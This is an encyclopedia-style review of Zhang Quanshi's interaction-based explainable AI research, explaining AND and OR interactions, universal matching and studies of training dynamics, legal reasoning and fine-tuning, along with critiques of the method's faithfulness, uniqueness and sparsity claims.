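# Critiques and international reception of Zhang Quanshi's interaction-based explainable AI program

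## How the program turns a network's output into interactions

Explainable AI research tries to account for why a trained machine-learning model, usually a deep neural network, gives the output it gives. A network labels a photograph or predicts the next word of a sentence using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read a reason directly from them. A common approach gives each part of the input an importance score. Since 2020, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University led by Zhang Quanshi (Quanshi Zhang in the papers) has instead studied interactions, which are effects on the output that belong to a set of input parts acting together. The group holds that a short list of interactions can account for a network's output on a given input and on every partly hidden version of that input. Many of the objections that bear on this program come from an older argument over Shapley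 values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players. Other researchers had already used this rule to score single input parts.

According to the biography *Quanshi Zhang*, Zhang earned a bachelor's degree in machine intelligence at Peking University in 2009 and a doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 2014, then joined Song-Chun Zhu at the University of California, Los Angeles, as a postdoctoral researcher. He is now an associate professor in Shanghai. The papers on the John Hopcroft Center's page *Quanshi Zhang* predate the program and deal with interpretable image networks and with object parts mined from such networks. The interaction papers start in 2020, when dblp's bibliography page *Quanshi Zhang* lists five between July and October. One of them, *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020), measured the extra credit that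 a group of words earns when it is treated as a single player in the game. Another, *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (Zhang et al.), argued that dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, works by weakening interactions. A year later, *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) adopted the quantity that the program has mostly relied on since, which John Harsanyi published in 1963 for bargaining games.

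The program grew quickly after that. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) counted more than 15 papers by the group in this direction in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, and Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted more than 30 in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*. In *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs*, Zhou, Ren and Zhang (2025) presented interactions as a candidate foundation for the whole subject of explaining DNNs. The newest full statement of the method is *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, August 2026).

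### From masked inputs to a table of scores

The method explains one output for one input at a time. The user first divides the input into n variables, each of which the method treats as a single unit. In a sentence these are usually words or phrases, in an image they are patches, and in a 3D scan of a motorbike they might be the seat, the handle and the front wheel. N is the full set of variables, and T is any subset of N.

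The next step is to mask input variables. A network takes an input of fixed form, so a user cannot delete a patch from an image. Instead, the program replaces each masked variable with its baseline value and treats it as absent. The masked input $x_T$ keeps the original values of the variables in T and sets all others to their baseline values. Thus $x_N$ is the original input, and $x_\emptyset$ is the input with every variable masked.

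The user then runs the network on all $2^n$ masked inputs and records the output score $v(x_T)$ for each. For a classifier, this is usually the log-odds of the correct class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where p is the probability the network gives to that class. A log-odds of 0 means a probability of 50 per cent, and 4 means about 98 per cent. Ten variables produce a manageable 1,024 masked inputs, but 25 would produce more than 33 million, so the program's experiments keep n at around ten.

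The rest of the method is arithmetic on this table. Unlike mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by studying its internal activations and weights, the method does not look for the neurons responsible for the output. Zhang and colleagues draw this contrast in their 2026 paper, where they say that the whole network encodes an interaction and that no particular neuron need correspond to it.

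### AND interactions and universal matching

The program's basic quantity is the AND interaction, also called the Harsanyi interaction or Harsanyi dividend. For a set S of input variables it is

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\big[v(x_T)-v(x_\emptyset)\big],$$

where |S| is the number of variables in S. The formula takes the score with all of S visible and strips out whatever smaller subsets already explain. For one variable it gives $v(x_{\{1\}})-v(x_\emptyset)$, the change in score when that variable alone becomes visible. For a pair it gives $v(x_{\{1,2\}})-v(x_{\{1\}})-v(x_{\{2\}})+v(x_\emptyset)$, which is what the two variables achieve together beyond the sum of what each achieves alone. For three variables it subtracts the pairs as well, then adds back the single scores that it has now removed once too often, and so on upward.

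A stock example in the papers is the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" jointly mean "calm down", a meaning that none of them carries alone. If the network has picked this up, the set of three should have a sizeable I(S), and masking any one of the words should remove it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, illustrate the same idea with a physics prompt: the words "laws", "of" and "motion" form an interaction that adds 0.41 to a language model's score for the next word "acceleration". The number of variables in an interaction is its order, so this one has order three. (The group also has a parallel line of work, recently in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which measures pairs of variables only. There "order" refers to the number of other variables visible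 at the time.)

Some of the papers don't subtract $v(x_\emptyset)$. This doesn't change the interaction of any non-empty S, because the sum has equal numbers of plus and minus signs, so the constant cancels. It changes only the interaction of the empty set, which is 0 under the formula above and $v(x_\emptyset)$ without the subtraction.

The theorem that the program calls universal matching says that these effects add back up to the scores. For every subset S of N,

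$$v(x_S)=v(x_\emptyset)+\sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq S}I(T).$$

The network's predicted score on a masked input is the score with everything masked plus the effects of all interactions whose members are all still visible. This prediction is exact for all $2^n$ masked inputs. When the definition of each I(T) is substituted into this sum, each score $v(x_L)$ appears once for every set T that lies between L and S, with alternating signs. These terms cancel unless L = S, leaving only $v(x_S)$. The proof uses only the table of scores and no property of the network that produced them.

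*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) adds that the Harsanyi dividend is the only assignment of AND effects that satisfies all of these equations. The paper calls a measure "faithful" if it satisfies them. This is narrower than the usual sense, which is how well an explanation reflects what the network computes.

An exact account with $2^n$ terms is no shorter than the table it came from. If only a few of the terms are large, or salient, a reader can ignore the rest, and the account becomes an explanation in the ordinary sense. The group reports this sparsity from experiments and has derived it under stated assumptions about the network.

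### Three words, eight scores

A small case with invented numbers shows the whole calculation. Let a sentence have three words, numbered 1 to 3, and let the network return these scores:

| Words left visible | Output score | AND interaction of that set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 0 |

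Words 1 and 2 each score 1 alone, so each has an interaction of 1. Together they score 4, so the pair's interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. Word 3 never changes the score, so every interaction that includes it is zero. For the triple, the calculation is 4 − (4 + 1 + 1) + (1 + 1 + 0) − 0 = 0. Only three of the seven possible non-empty interactions are therefore non-zero, and adding up those whose words are all visible reproduces each score in the table. With words 1 and 3 visible, for instance, only the interaction of word 1 counts, and the prediction is 1. With all three words visible, the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

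### How Shapley values come out of the interactions

A player's Shapley value is the average amount the total rises when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could arrive. The three words in the example can arrive in six orders. Word 1 adds 1 in the three orders where it arrives before word 2 and adds 3 in the three where it arrives after, so its Shapley value is 2. Word 2 also gets 2 by symmetry, and word 3 gets 0.

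Harsanyi's interactions give the same answer by a different route. Each interaction splits its effect equally among its members, and a variable's Shapley value is the sum of its shares:

$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}.$$

Word 1 gets all of its own interaction, which is 1, plus half of the pair's 2, which again makes 2. Ren and colleagues credit this result to Harsanyi. Their 2021 paper uses it to argue that interactions are the more elementary quantity and that Shapley values are one way of dividing them among single variables. They also show that two later measures for groups of variables, the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, are reallocations of the same effects.

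Converting interactions to Shapley values loses information, which is much of the reason the program exists. Suppose a second network added 2 for word 1 and 2 for word 2, with no joint effect. Its Shapley values would also be 2, 2 and 0, but its list of interactions would differ from the first network's.

The program's first measure, from 2020, was the Shapley value of a coalition that always plays as one unit, minus the values its members would get if each played without the others. In the same example, words 1 and 2 are worth 4 as a unit and 1 each without the other, so the difference is again 2. In larger cases the two measures diverge, because the Harsanyi version lists every set separately, while the 2020 version combines all the interactions inside a group into one figure, where positive and negative ones can offset each other. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this offsetting in the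 2020 paper by searching for the groupings with the most positive and the most negative totals.

### OR interactions and the split between the two kinds

Some patterns are clumsy to express with AND interactions. In the review "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective may be enough for the network to predict a negative verdict, and the second may add little. Suppose the score is 0 with both adjectives masked and −3 whenever at least one is visible. Matching this with AND interactions takes three terms: −3 for "boring", −3 for "disappointing", and a correction of +3 for the pair. An OR interaction, an effect that appears when at least one member of the set is visible, takes a single term of −3.

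For a non-empty set S its formula is

$$I_{\mathrm{or}}(S)=-\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_{N\setminus T}),$$

where $N\setminus T$ means every variable outside T. The AND formula builds up from the fully masked input, while this one works down from the complete input. For a single variable it gives the drop in score when the user masks that variable and leaves all the others visible. As Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, point out, an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the roles of "masked" and "present" swapped. It also has a matching theorem of its own: the score on any masked input equals $v(x_\emptyset)$ plus all OR interactions that have at least one visible member.

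Either kind alone can therefore reproduce the entire table. In the three-word example the OR version assigns 3 to word 1, 3 to word 2 and −2 to the pair. The program's current practice is to use both kinds and let an optimizer divide the work. It splits every score into two parts,

$$v_{\mathrm{and}}(x_T)=0.5\,v(x_T)+\gamma_T,\qquad v_{\mathrm{or}}(x_T)=0.5\,v(x_T)-\gamma_T,$$

and computes AND interactions from the first and OR interactions from the second. The two parts always sum to the true score, so the combined account still matches exactly, whatever the values of $\gamma_T$. Those values, one for each of the $2^n$ subsets, are free. The optimizer picks them to minimize $\sum_S |I_{\mathrm{and}}(S)|+|I_{\mathrm{or}}(S)|$, a penalty of the kind that statisticians call a lasso, which tends to push small terms to zero. Two papers of 2026 use the same recipe on new questions: *How Does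 Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) on networks with some of their weights removed, and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) on language models that answer differently when a prompt changes.

Minimizing the penalty does not always give a unique answer. In the three-word example, the AND version has a total size of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and the OR version 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. A mixed version with two terms, an OR interaction of 1 and an AND interaction of 3, both on the pair of words 1 and 2, also matches every row of the table and has a total of 4. No version can have a smaller total, because all interactions are active on the full sentence and must add up to 4. The penalty is therefore the same for the mixed version and the AND version, though they explain the output quite differently. Chen and colleagues give a similar example with a small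 logical formula and treat the ambiguity of the split as an open difficulty for the method. In the 2026 statement, Zhang and colleagues say that AND and OR terms are not the only possible representation of what a network encodes, and describe their work as projecting the network's patterns onto the space of interactions.

That paper also lets the optimizer miss each of the $2^n$ scores by up to a small tolerance if this makes the list shorter. Li and Zhang had already described this option in their technical note.

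### What the user decides

Researchers must make four choices before they can get any result. The first is what counts as an input variable and how many variables to use. For image networks, the 2026 paper divides an early layer of the network into a 5 × 5 grid and takes the ten most active blocks as variables. The other fifteen blocks stay visible even in the input that counts as fully masked. For language models, the paper uses ten meaningful words or phrases picked by hand from the prompt. In the 2024 paper on training dynamics, Ren and colleagues instead drew ten image patches at random and treated every token of a sentence as a variable.

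The baseline value varies between papers. The 2020 paper replaced words with vectors of zeros. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) used the dataset average for tables and most images, zero for handwritten digits, and the centre of the point cloud for 3D objects. More recent work on language models uses a vector meant to represent no information. The 2021 paper learned the baseline, using an optimizer that starts from the average and adjusts it within a small range to shorten the list of interactions.

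The output score is usually the log-odds of the correct class or the next word, but the earliest papers used the network's raw score for the class, before it is converted to a probability. In their fine-tuning study, Zhang and colleagues add up the log-odds of each successive token when the answer is several words long.

Finally, an interaction counts as salient if it exceeds a threshold. Li and Zhang set the threshold at 5 per cent of the largest interaction on that input, as does the sparsity paper by Ren and colleagues. In the three-word example, this would be 0.1. The 2024 dynamics paper instead uses 3 per cent of the average difference in score between the full and the fully masked input. The 2026 statement lowers this to 2 per cent and uses the same figure to limit the optimizer's error on each score.

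## The case its authors make for interactions

Universal matching would hold even for an untrained network or a table of random numbers, so the group needs further reasons to think that a list of interactions describes something a network has learned. Zhou and colleagues present the program as a reply to critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who urged people in 2019 to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes settings and use interpretable models instead. They answer that most older explanation methods had no firm theory behind them, whereas interactions have provable or measurable properties.

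The group wants an explanation to be a short list of separate items, each with a number attached. Together, the items should match the network's score on every masked input. They should also recur in other inputs of the same class and in other networks trained for the same task, and push the output in a consistent direction. A combination that matters once, in one network, could easily be an accident. In the talk *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*, Deng (2025) called interactions that behave this way elementary inference patterns. Much of the argument depends on recurrence and consistency, because Ren and colleagues concede that older surrogate models could match a network's output without using the same patterns.

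### The founding test of 2023

Li and Zhang tested these requirements. They started from the program's weakest point, writing that a decomposition that always adds up might be "just a mathematical game without clear meanings".

They trained networks on six classification tasks. Two used small tables of data: classifying tic-tac-toe endgames as won or not won, and identifying an indoor location from the strength of seven wifi signals. Three used images: distinguishing handwritten threes from other digits, faces with eyeglasses from faces without, and birds from patches of background. The last used 3D scans of objects such as motorbikes, with eight to ten labelled parts each. The networks included five-layer models with 100 units per hidden layer, standard image networks (LeNet, AlexNet, VGG and ResNet), and two networks for 3D scans (PointNet and PointNet++).

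| Requirement | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few interactions per input | Number above 5 per cent of the largest | About 20 to 80 |
| Recurrence across inputs of a class | Share of an input's salient interactions that appear in a dictionary of the most frequent ones | 30 to 100 entries usually cover more than 60 to 80 per cent |
| Recurrence across networks | Share of one network's salient interactions that are also salient in another | 0.5 to 0.95, against less than 0.05 for random sets |
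| Consistent direction | Share of inputs on which a salient interaction has its more common sign | Usually above 0.8 |

Whether 20 to 80 salient interactions is a short list depends on n. The nine squares of a tic-tac-toe board form 512 possible sets, but seven wifi signals form only 128, so even 20 salient interactions would be about one in six of them.

For the dictionary, Li and Zhang doubled the threshold to 10 per cent and looked at one class at a time. In tic-tac-toe they used only boards with the same winning line, which all share the decisive pattern by construction. The coverage figures are good evidence that a network treats similar inputs alike, but weaker evidence that one dictionary covers the whole task.

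Comparing networks is more demanding, because two networks with different starting values or designs have no internal features that a researcher can simply match up. The result varies widely mostly because of the threshold, which Li and Zhang kept at 5 per cent for the second network but raised from 5 to 30 per cent for the first. At equal thresholds, the second network may therefore share only about half of the first one's salient interactions, though it shares nearly all of the largest ones. Both figures are far above the random baseline. But that baseline draws on sets of every size, while trained networks tend to have interactions among small sets, so a fairer baseline would use sets of matching sizes.

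The measure of direction cannot fall below 0.5, the value for an interaction that raises the score on half the inputs and lowers it on the other half. It is also calculated within one class at a time, so a high value means that an interaction consistently affects the score in the same direction for that class, but not that it distinguishes the class from others.

Li and Zhang also tested networks that ought to fail, and the results are the best answer to the charge that interactions are only a mathematical game. In one experiment they assigned random labels to a growing share of the wifi training data, and in another they blended growing amounts of noise into the inputs. Both times the dictionary covered fewer salient interactions, and the directions became less consistent. The interactions still summed to the output in every network, so recurrence and consistency measure something that the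 algebra does not guarantee, and they fall when there is less to learn. In a third experiment the birds were all blue and the backgrounds all red, so that colour alone solved the task, and interactions among several patches made up a smaller share of the total.

If the method is sound, these results mean that a trained network handles a class of inputs with a fairly small set of combinations, many of which also appear in other networks. Even so, Li and Zhang thought it "still hard to say that the interaction concept is an essential explanation" of a network. They listed four open problems: explaining how a network learns, separating what it has memorized from what it reasons out, judging whether its detailed logic is correct, and extracting interactions that generalize. In 2024, Chen, Lou and colleagues addressed the last problem with a method for finding interactions that several networks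 share. Other papers from the group have addressed the other three.

### How interactions change during training

*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) first described a regular pattern in how networks acquire interactions, and Ren and colleagues derived it mathematically that year. They checked it on image networks, the language network BERT with film reviews, and a network for 3D scans.

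Before training, most interaction strength lies in the middle orders. This may be partly because there are more sets of middle size, since ten variables form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. In the first phase of training, the network loses its middle- and high-order interactions and gains low-order ones, mainly single variables and pairs. In the second phase, it gradually adds larger ones. This phase begins at about the time when the gap between the network's error on new data and its error on the training data starts to widen. That gap is the usual sign of over-fitting, in which a network learns chance patterns in its training examples.

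Ren and colleagues explain the second phase as a regression problem. Universal matching lets them write the finished network's scores as a weighted sum of switches, one for each interaction, where a switch is on if the masked input triggers that interaction. They then treat the unfinished network as one with noisy switches, and they give the switch for a set T a noise variance of $2^{|T|}\sigma^2$. The best weights under that noise are

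$$\hat w=\big(J^\top J+2^n\,\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)^{-1}J^\top y.$$

Here J holds the switch settings for all $2^n$ masked inputs, y holds the finished network's scores relative to the fully masked input, and c lists the noise variances. The term with c shrinks every weight towards zero, and its strength doubles with each variable added to the set. The penalty on an interaction of order five is therefore 16 times that on a single variable. As training proceeds, σ falls and the penalty weakens, so higher-order interactions can grow. The predicted distributions over orders closely match the measured ones early, midway and late in the second phase.

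The derivation assumes that training works like a steady loss of noise, and that the noise grows by that particular rule. It also assumes the target, which consists of the finished network's own interactions. The theory explains the sequence in which small and large interactions arrive, but it cannot predict which ones a network will end up with.

Zhou and colleagues gather evidence that large interactions, those with many input variables, are over-fitted. The interactions a network uses on training images overlap less with those it uses on test images as their order, the number of variables involved, rises. Networks also use larger interactions on mislabelled examples. When random noise is added to an input, the variance of an interaction's effect grows exponentially with its order.

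Some of the poor generalization of high-order interactions could come from the difficulty of measuring them. An interaction of order k is a sum of $2^k$ scores with alternating signs, so if the scores had independent errors of equal size, its variance would double with every added variable. In their fine-tuning study, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that small noise in the output can greatly affect high-order interactions, and they let the optimizer remove some of that noise.

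On this basis, Zhou and colleagues discuss interactions as a possible "first-principles explanation" of deep networks, meaning a single set of axioms and theorems that covers what a network knows, how well it generalizes, how easily small changes to an input fool it, and how it learns. They treat learning dynamics as the core evidence because they consider it much harder to predict how a model changes than to explain a finished one. They add that interactions give a common account of 14 methods for scoring single input variables, and of 12 methods for improving the chance that adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool one network, also fool others.

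The results are broad but less unified than the list suggests. Some, such as the finding that networks favour very low and very high orders, rest on the group's separate measure for pairs of variables, where "order" has its other meaning. Still, if the account of training is sound, it would connect a network's generalization to particular items in its explanation, which the gap between two error rates cannot do.

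### Memorized and mistaken patterns

Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked on the second problem from 2023 in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*. They compared a language model's interactions on a question with and without the premise needed to answer it. For example, a model asked to complete a sentence about the job of Emily, Caren's colleague, can draw only on what it memorized in training. If the prompt first includes the premise that Caren is a schoolteacher, the model can infer the answer.

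Lou and colleagues count interactions that appear without the premise as memorization and changes caused by the premise as in-context reasoning, excluding changes that logically irrelevant text would also cause. In their experiments, the premise offset almost all the complex memorized interactions and introduced some fairly simple new ones. However, they define these changes as reasoning, so a model that merely copied "teacher" from the premise would seem to qualify.

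The third problem was whether a network's detailed logic is correct. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that reach the right legal judgment do so on proper grounds. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), describes the experiments in detail.

Two senior lawyers chose ten informative phrases from each case, and 16 legal experts and volunteers sorted them into three groups: relevant phrases, which bear directly on the judgment; irrelevant phrases, which do not; and forbidden phrases, which are misleading, for example because they describe somebody else's crime. An AND interaction counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden phrase. The reliable part of an OR interaction is proportional to the share of its phrases that are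 relevant. The main score is the reliable share of total interaction strength, where strength is the size of an effect regardless of its sign.

The team tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Two were general models (Qwen2.5 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1) and two were legal ones (SaulLM for English and BAI-Law for Chinese). The cases came from five datasets, 100 from each. The team found that over half of the interactions were unsound as grounds for the judgment, and that roughly 60 per cent or more of the effects cancelled out. Most of the strength was in low-order interactions, which the team likened to a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. The team took this as a challenge to the belief that language models reason in long chains. But the method scores the words of the judgment directly from the prompt, so the results are weak evidence about models that write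 out their reasoning first.

In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM correctly gave "Assault" for Andy. The phrases "slightly injured" and "bit" rightly raised the score, by 0.47 and 0.33. But "with a shovel" added 0.93 and "death" subtracted 1.04, although both describe Bob's crime. Only 41.5 per cent of the interaction strength was reliable, and BAI-Law was only slightly better at 44.5 per cent.

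If the method is sound, a correct verdict can rest partly on another person's actions, and a test of accuracy would miss it. The size of the problem is harder to judge because the effects partly cancel. Besides the effects for the shovel and the death, the team singles out an effect of 0.19 for "injuring", also from Bob's crime, and the three add up to only 0.08. A model that represented Bob's crime and then discounted it when judging Andy could produce large effects with opposite signs, and the reliability score would count them all as faults. Chen and colleagues also qualify what such effects represent, writing that the exact match only "partially guarantees that we can roughly consider" each interaction an inference pattern.

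In another case, Andy is "a judge" and now the victim of a robbery, and SaulLM outputs "Robbery". When the team changed his occupation to "a volunteer" or "a programmer", the output became "Not mentioned", but "a lawyer" and "a policeman" left it unchanged. The interaction between the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" fell from 0.22 for the judge to 0.06 for the volunteer. The interactions suggest a bias that is easier to check than the previous case, because anyone can change the occupation and run the model again without masking.

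### What fine-tuning adds and removes

In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues applied these tools to supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further on example answers, to explain why it sometimes helps a large model and sometimes harms it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to label emotions in Reddit comments. They also trained the two Qwen models on legal questions and Gemma-3-4B on general instructions. At successive points in training, they sorted the interactions into those that fine-tuning had removed, preserved or added.

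Two measures served to judge the quality of each group. Generalizability, γ, is the share of interaction strength that a second model has in common with the first. The second model has a different architecture and the same fine-tuning data, and an interaction counts as common if it is salient in both models with the same sign. The other measure is the share of the effects that survives cancellation,

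$$\rho=\frac{\big|\sum_S I(S)\big|}{\sum_S |I(S)|},$$

where the sums run over all AND and OR interactions in the group. Effects of 3 and −3 give a ρ of zero, and two effects of 3 give 100 per cent.

Most removals happened within about the first 1,000 training steps, which Zhang and colleagues call the denoising stage. The removed interactions were mostly of high order, with γ and ρ both close to zero. The preserved interactions were mostly of low order, and in most cases more than half of their strength was common to both models. The few new interactions from the denoising stage scored well on both measures. Many more appeared later, and these were large and mostly cancelled each other out. They accumulated as the gap between training and test error widened. Preserved interactions alone predicted the next token better than removed ones alone. The group concludes that fine-tuning mostly removes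 noise and strengthens what a model already has, and that developers should stop fine-tuning early.

Each training step used 64 examples, so the 1,000 steps amount to roughly one pass through the 58,000 Reddit comments. The runs were set to last 30 passes, many more than is usual for fine-tuning a language model, so over-fitting late in such a run is unsurprising.

The contrast between preserved and removed interactions also follows partly from how they are defined. An interaction counts as preserved only if it stays above the threshold at every checkpoint. This favours large interactions, which Li and Zhang had already found are more likely to recur in other networks. Real reasons for and against an answer would also cancel out, so a low ρ does not prove that the interactions are noise.

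The evidence for generalizability is weaker than one would expect from the number of models. Zhang and colleagues did not measure γ for Gemma because they had no second model to compare it with. On the legal data, they compared the two Qwen models, which belong to the same family, with each other. The analysis also covers only the first token of each answer. If the method is sound, the study shows what kind of pattern a model gains and loses as it over-fits. Developers can already tell from test error when to stop training, and interactions would also show them what went wrong.

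### What the authors leave open

Zhang is a co-author of every study behind these results, from the 2023 test to the work on fine-tuning. Some of the studies also have co-authors at other institutions. *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*, another study of learning dynamics, by Ren, Zheng and colleagues, has two from the University of California, Los Angeles. But none of the results is a replication by an outside team. The results connect most firmly with evidence that doesn't depend on the method in two places, the change of occupation in the robbery case and the timing of the gap between training and test error.

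Zhou and colleagues end their case for first principles with a list of limitations. The computation needed to find interactions grows exponentially with the number of variables, and nobody has a baseline value that is guaranteed to carry no information. The theory does not yet explain some well-known phenomena, such as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. It is also unclear how to use interactions to improve a network. The obvious approach is to penalize high-order interactions during training, but Zhou and colleagues expect this to make the optimization unstable.

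Their remaining caveat is that the short list of AND and OR interactions is "merely an equivalent explanation" of a network's scores on masked inputs, while the network itself encodes "a much more complex function".

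## Whether an exact match shows what the network does

In the paper that brought Harsanyi's formula into the program, Ren and colleagues write that the explanation's faithfulness is "theoretically guaranteed", because it reproduces the network's outputs on an exponential number of masked inputs. But under the program's own definitions, universal matching holds for any set of scores, so it gives no information about a particular network. Networks that work in different ways can also have identical interactions. The claim that interactions are concepts a network encodes therefore needs evidence beyond the match.

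The opening premise can be checked on a three-word sentence with eight arbitrary scores. The scores are 0 with everything masked; 7, 2 and 9 for the single words; 4 for words 1 and 2, 1 for words 1 and 3, and 8 for words 2 and 3; and 5 for the whole sentence. The AND formula turns these into effects of 7, 2 and 9 for the single words, −5, −15 and −3 for the pairs, and 10 for the triple. The seven effects must add up to 5, the score of the whole sentence, because the list of interactions is the table of scores in another form.

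An exact match therefore doesn't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. The interactions of a network with random starting weights also match its scores exactly, though Ren and colleagues describe these interactions in their 2024 paper on training dynamics as random patterns irrelevant to the task.

Networks that compute their scores differently can have the same interactions. One network might add 1 for each of two visible words and have a further unit that adds 2 only when both are visible. Another might count the visible words and square the count. Both return scores of 0, 1, 1 and 4, so both have interactions of 1, 1 and 2, although only the first has a part that detects the pair. A stored list of the four scores would have the same interactions. The two networks could also behave differently when one word in the sentence is swapped for another, because the interactions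 depend only on masked versions of the original sentence.

The program's answer, given by Ren and colleagues in 2024, is that a non-zero interaction means the network's entire function must "equivalently encode" an AND relationship, even though no explicit neuron models it. On that reading, interactions describe how a network behaves under masking, so two networks that behave alike should get the same description. The position is consistent, but it uses "encode" in a much weaker sense than most readers would assume, since the squared count also encodes the pair in this sense. In the 2026 statement, Zhang and colleagues suggest that interactions may be more fundamental to a network's representations than individual neurons. They are more modest in the discussion, where they recommend interactions as an analytical lens that is "not fully equivalent to the true function" of the network.

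Ren and colleagues objected that older surrogate models could match a network without using the same patterns. The same objection applies to a list of interactions, which is also a surrogate, fitted to the network's scores on masked versions of one input. Its match is exact rather than approximate only because it has at least as many adjustable numbers as there are scores, so this doesn't answer the objection.

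Chen and colleagues narrow the claim in another way. They usually explain eight to ten chosen words and leave the rest of the sentence visible. They write that faithfulness then covers only the logic among the chosen words, not everything the network does with the sentence. To test the approach without this restriction, they treated every token as a variable in 15-token film reviews. The salient interactions still fitted the network's outputs well across all 32,768 masked versions.

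### One set of scores, many lists

A list of interactions is unique if it contains only AND interactions, but not if it may also contain OR interactions. An OR over two words, such as "boring" and "disappointing", takes one OR interaction or three AND interactions. An OR over ten words takes one OR interaction or 1,023 AND interactions, one for every non-empty set of the words, with an effect of 1 if the set has an odd number of words and −1 if it has an even number. Conversely, an AND over ten words takes one AND interaction or 1,023 OR interactions. Such a network can therefore look simple or complex, depending on which kinds of interaction the analyst allows.

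With both AND and OR interactions available, ten variables give 2,046 non-empty interactions but only 1,023 scores to match, so infinitely many lists fit exactly. Chen and colleagues justify the program's preference for the smallest total with Occam's razor, arguing that people usually consider the sparsest explanation the most faithful. The rule works very well for the ten-word OR, where the choice is between a total of 1 and a total of 1,023. It also works well for their own logical formula, which combines three ANDs and one OR, because those four interactions have a lower penalty than a version with six ANDs.

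In other cases, as in the three-word example, different lists tie for the smallest total. A tie can even hide whether the words have a joint effect. Suppose a network adds 1 for each of two visible words. Two single effects of 1 describe this network. So do one AND interaction of 1 and one OR interaction of 1, both on the pair, because only the OR is active when one word is visible, giving a score of 1, and both are active when both words are visible, giving a score of 2. The two lists have the same length and total size, so here the penalty cannot distinguish a network that combines words from one that treats them separately, which is the distinction the program is meant to draw. Li and Zhang usually start the optimizer with an even split between AND and OR, which happens to produce the simpler reading in this case, but that starting point is a convention and provides no information about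 the network.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the ambiguity matters. For each of two BERT models, they ran the extraction twice on the same film review, with different random starting values for the split, and compared the 100 largest interactions of each kind. In the smaller model, the two runs shared 10.9 per cent of the AND interactions and 16.2 per cent of the OR interactions. In the larger model, they shared 17.8 and 20.9 per cent. If the sentence had ten variables, two sets of 100 drawn at random from the 1,023 candidates would share almost 10 per cent on average, so the smaller model's AND interactions would have overlapped barely more than expected by chance.

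Some of this disagreement is probably harmless, because a hundred is more than the usual number of salient interactions, and tiny ones can easily swap ranks. But the five largest interactions in the larger model also changed between the two runs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to local minima, separate solutions with similar totals. However, the penalty is a convex function of the split, so any local minimum is also a global one. Either many different splits tie for the smallest total, or the optimizer stopped too early. A longer run would help only if it stopped too early.

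### How much of the sparsity comes from the optimizer

An optimizer that searches for short lists of interactions will tend to produce short lists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that their objective encourages sparsity, and they tested whether the interactions are sparse in practice. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the networks, most of which had about 2,000 candidates. They then predicted the scores on all masked inputs using only the 100 largest interactions and a constant to make up for the rest, with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* likewise found a close fit for language models using the top 3 to 5 per cent of interactions. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) counted about 21.8 salient interactions per image for handwritten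 digits and 45.6 for small colour photographs, but acknowledged that nobody had proved sparsity for AND and OR interactions used together.

To match a table of 1,024 random scores exactly, the optimizer would need at least 1,023 non-zero interactions, however it split the scores. No choice of 100 interactions would come near an R² of 0.997 on such a table. The optimizer alone can therefore roughly halve the list of interactions, but it can't reduce it to a few dozen. Allowing a small error shortens the list further, which Li and Zhang openly describe as trading faithfulness for conciseness. Chen and colleagues also compared their lists with plain AND interactions, which involve no optimizer. Their lists were sparser, but most interactions were negligible with either method. Most of the reported sparsity therefore has to come from the networks' outputs, so it is a real finding that about 100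 numbers can approximate 1,024 scores.

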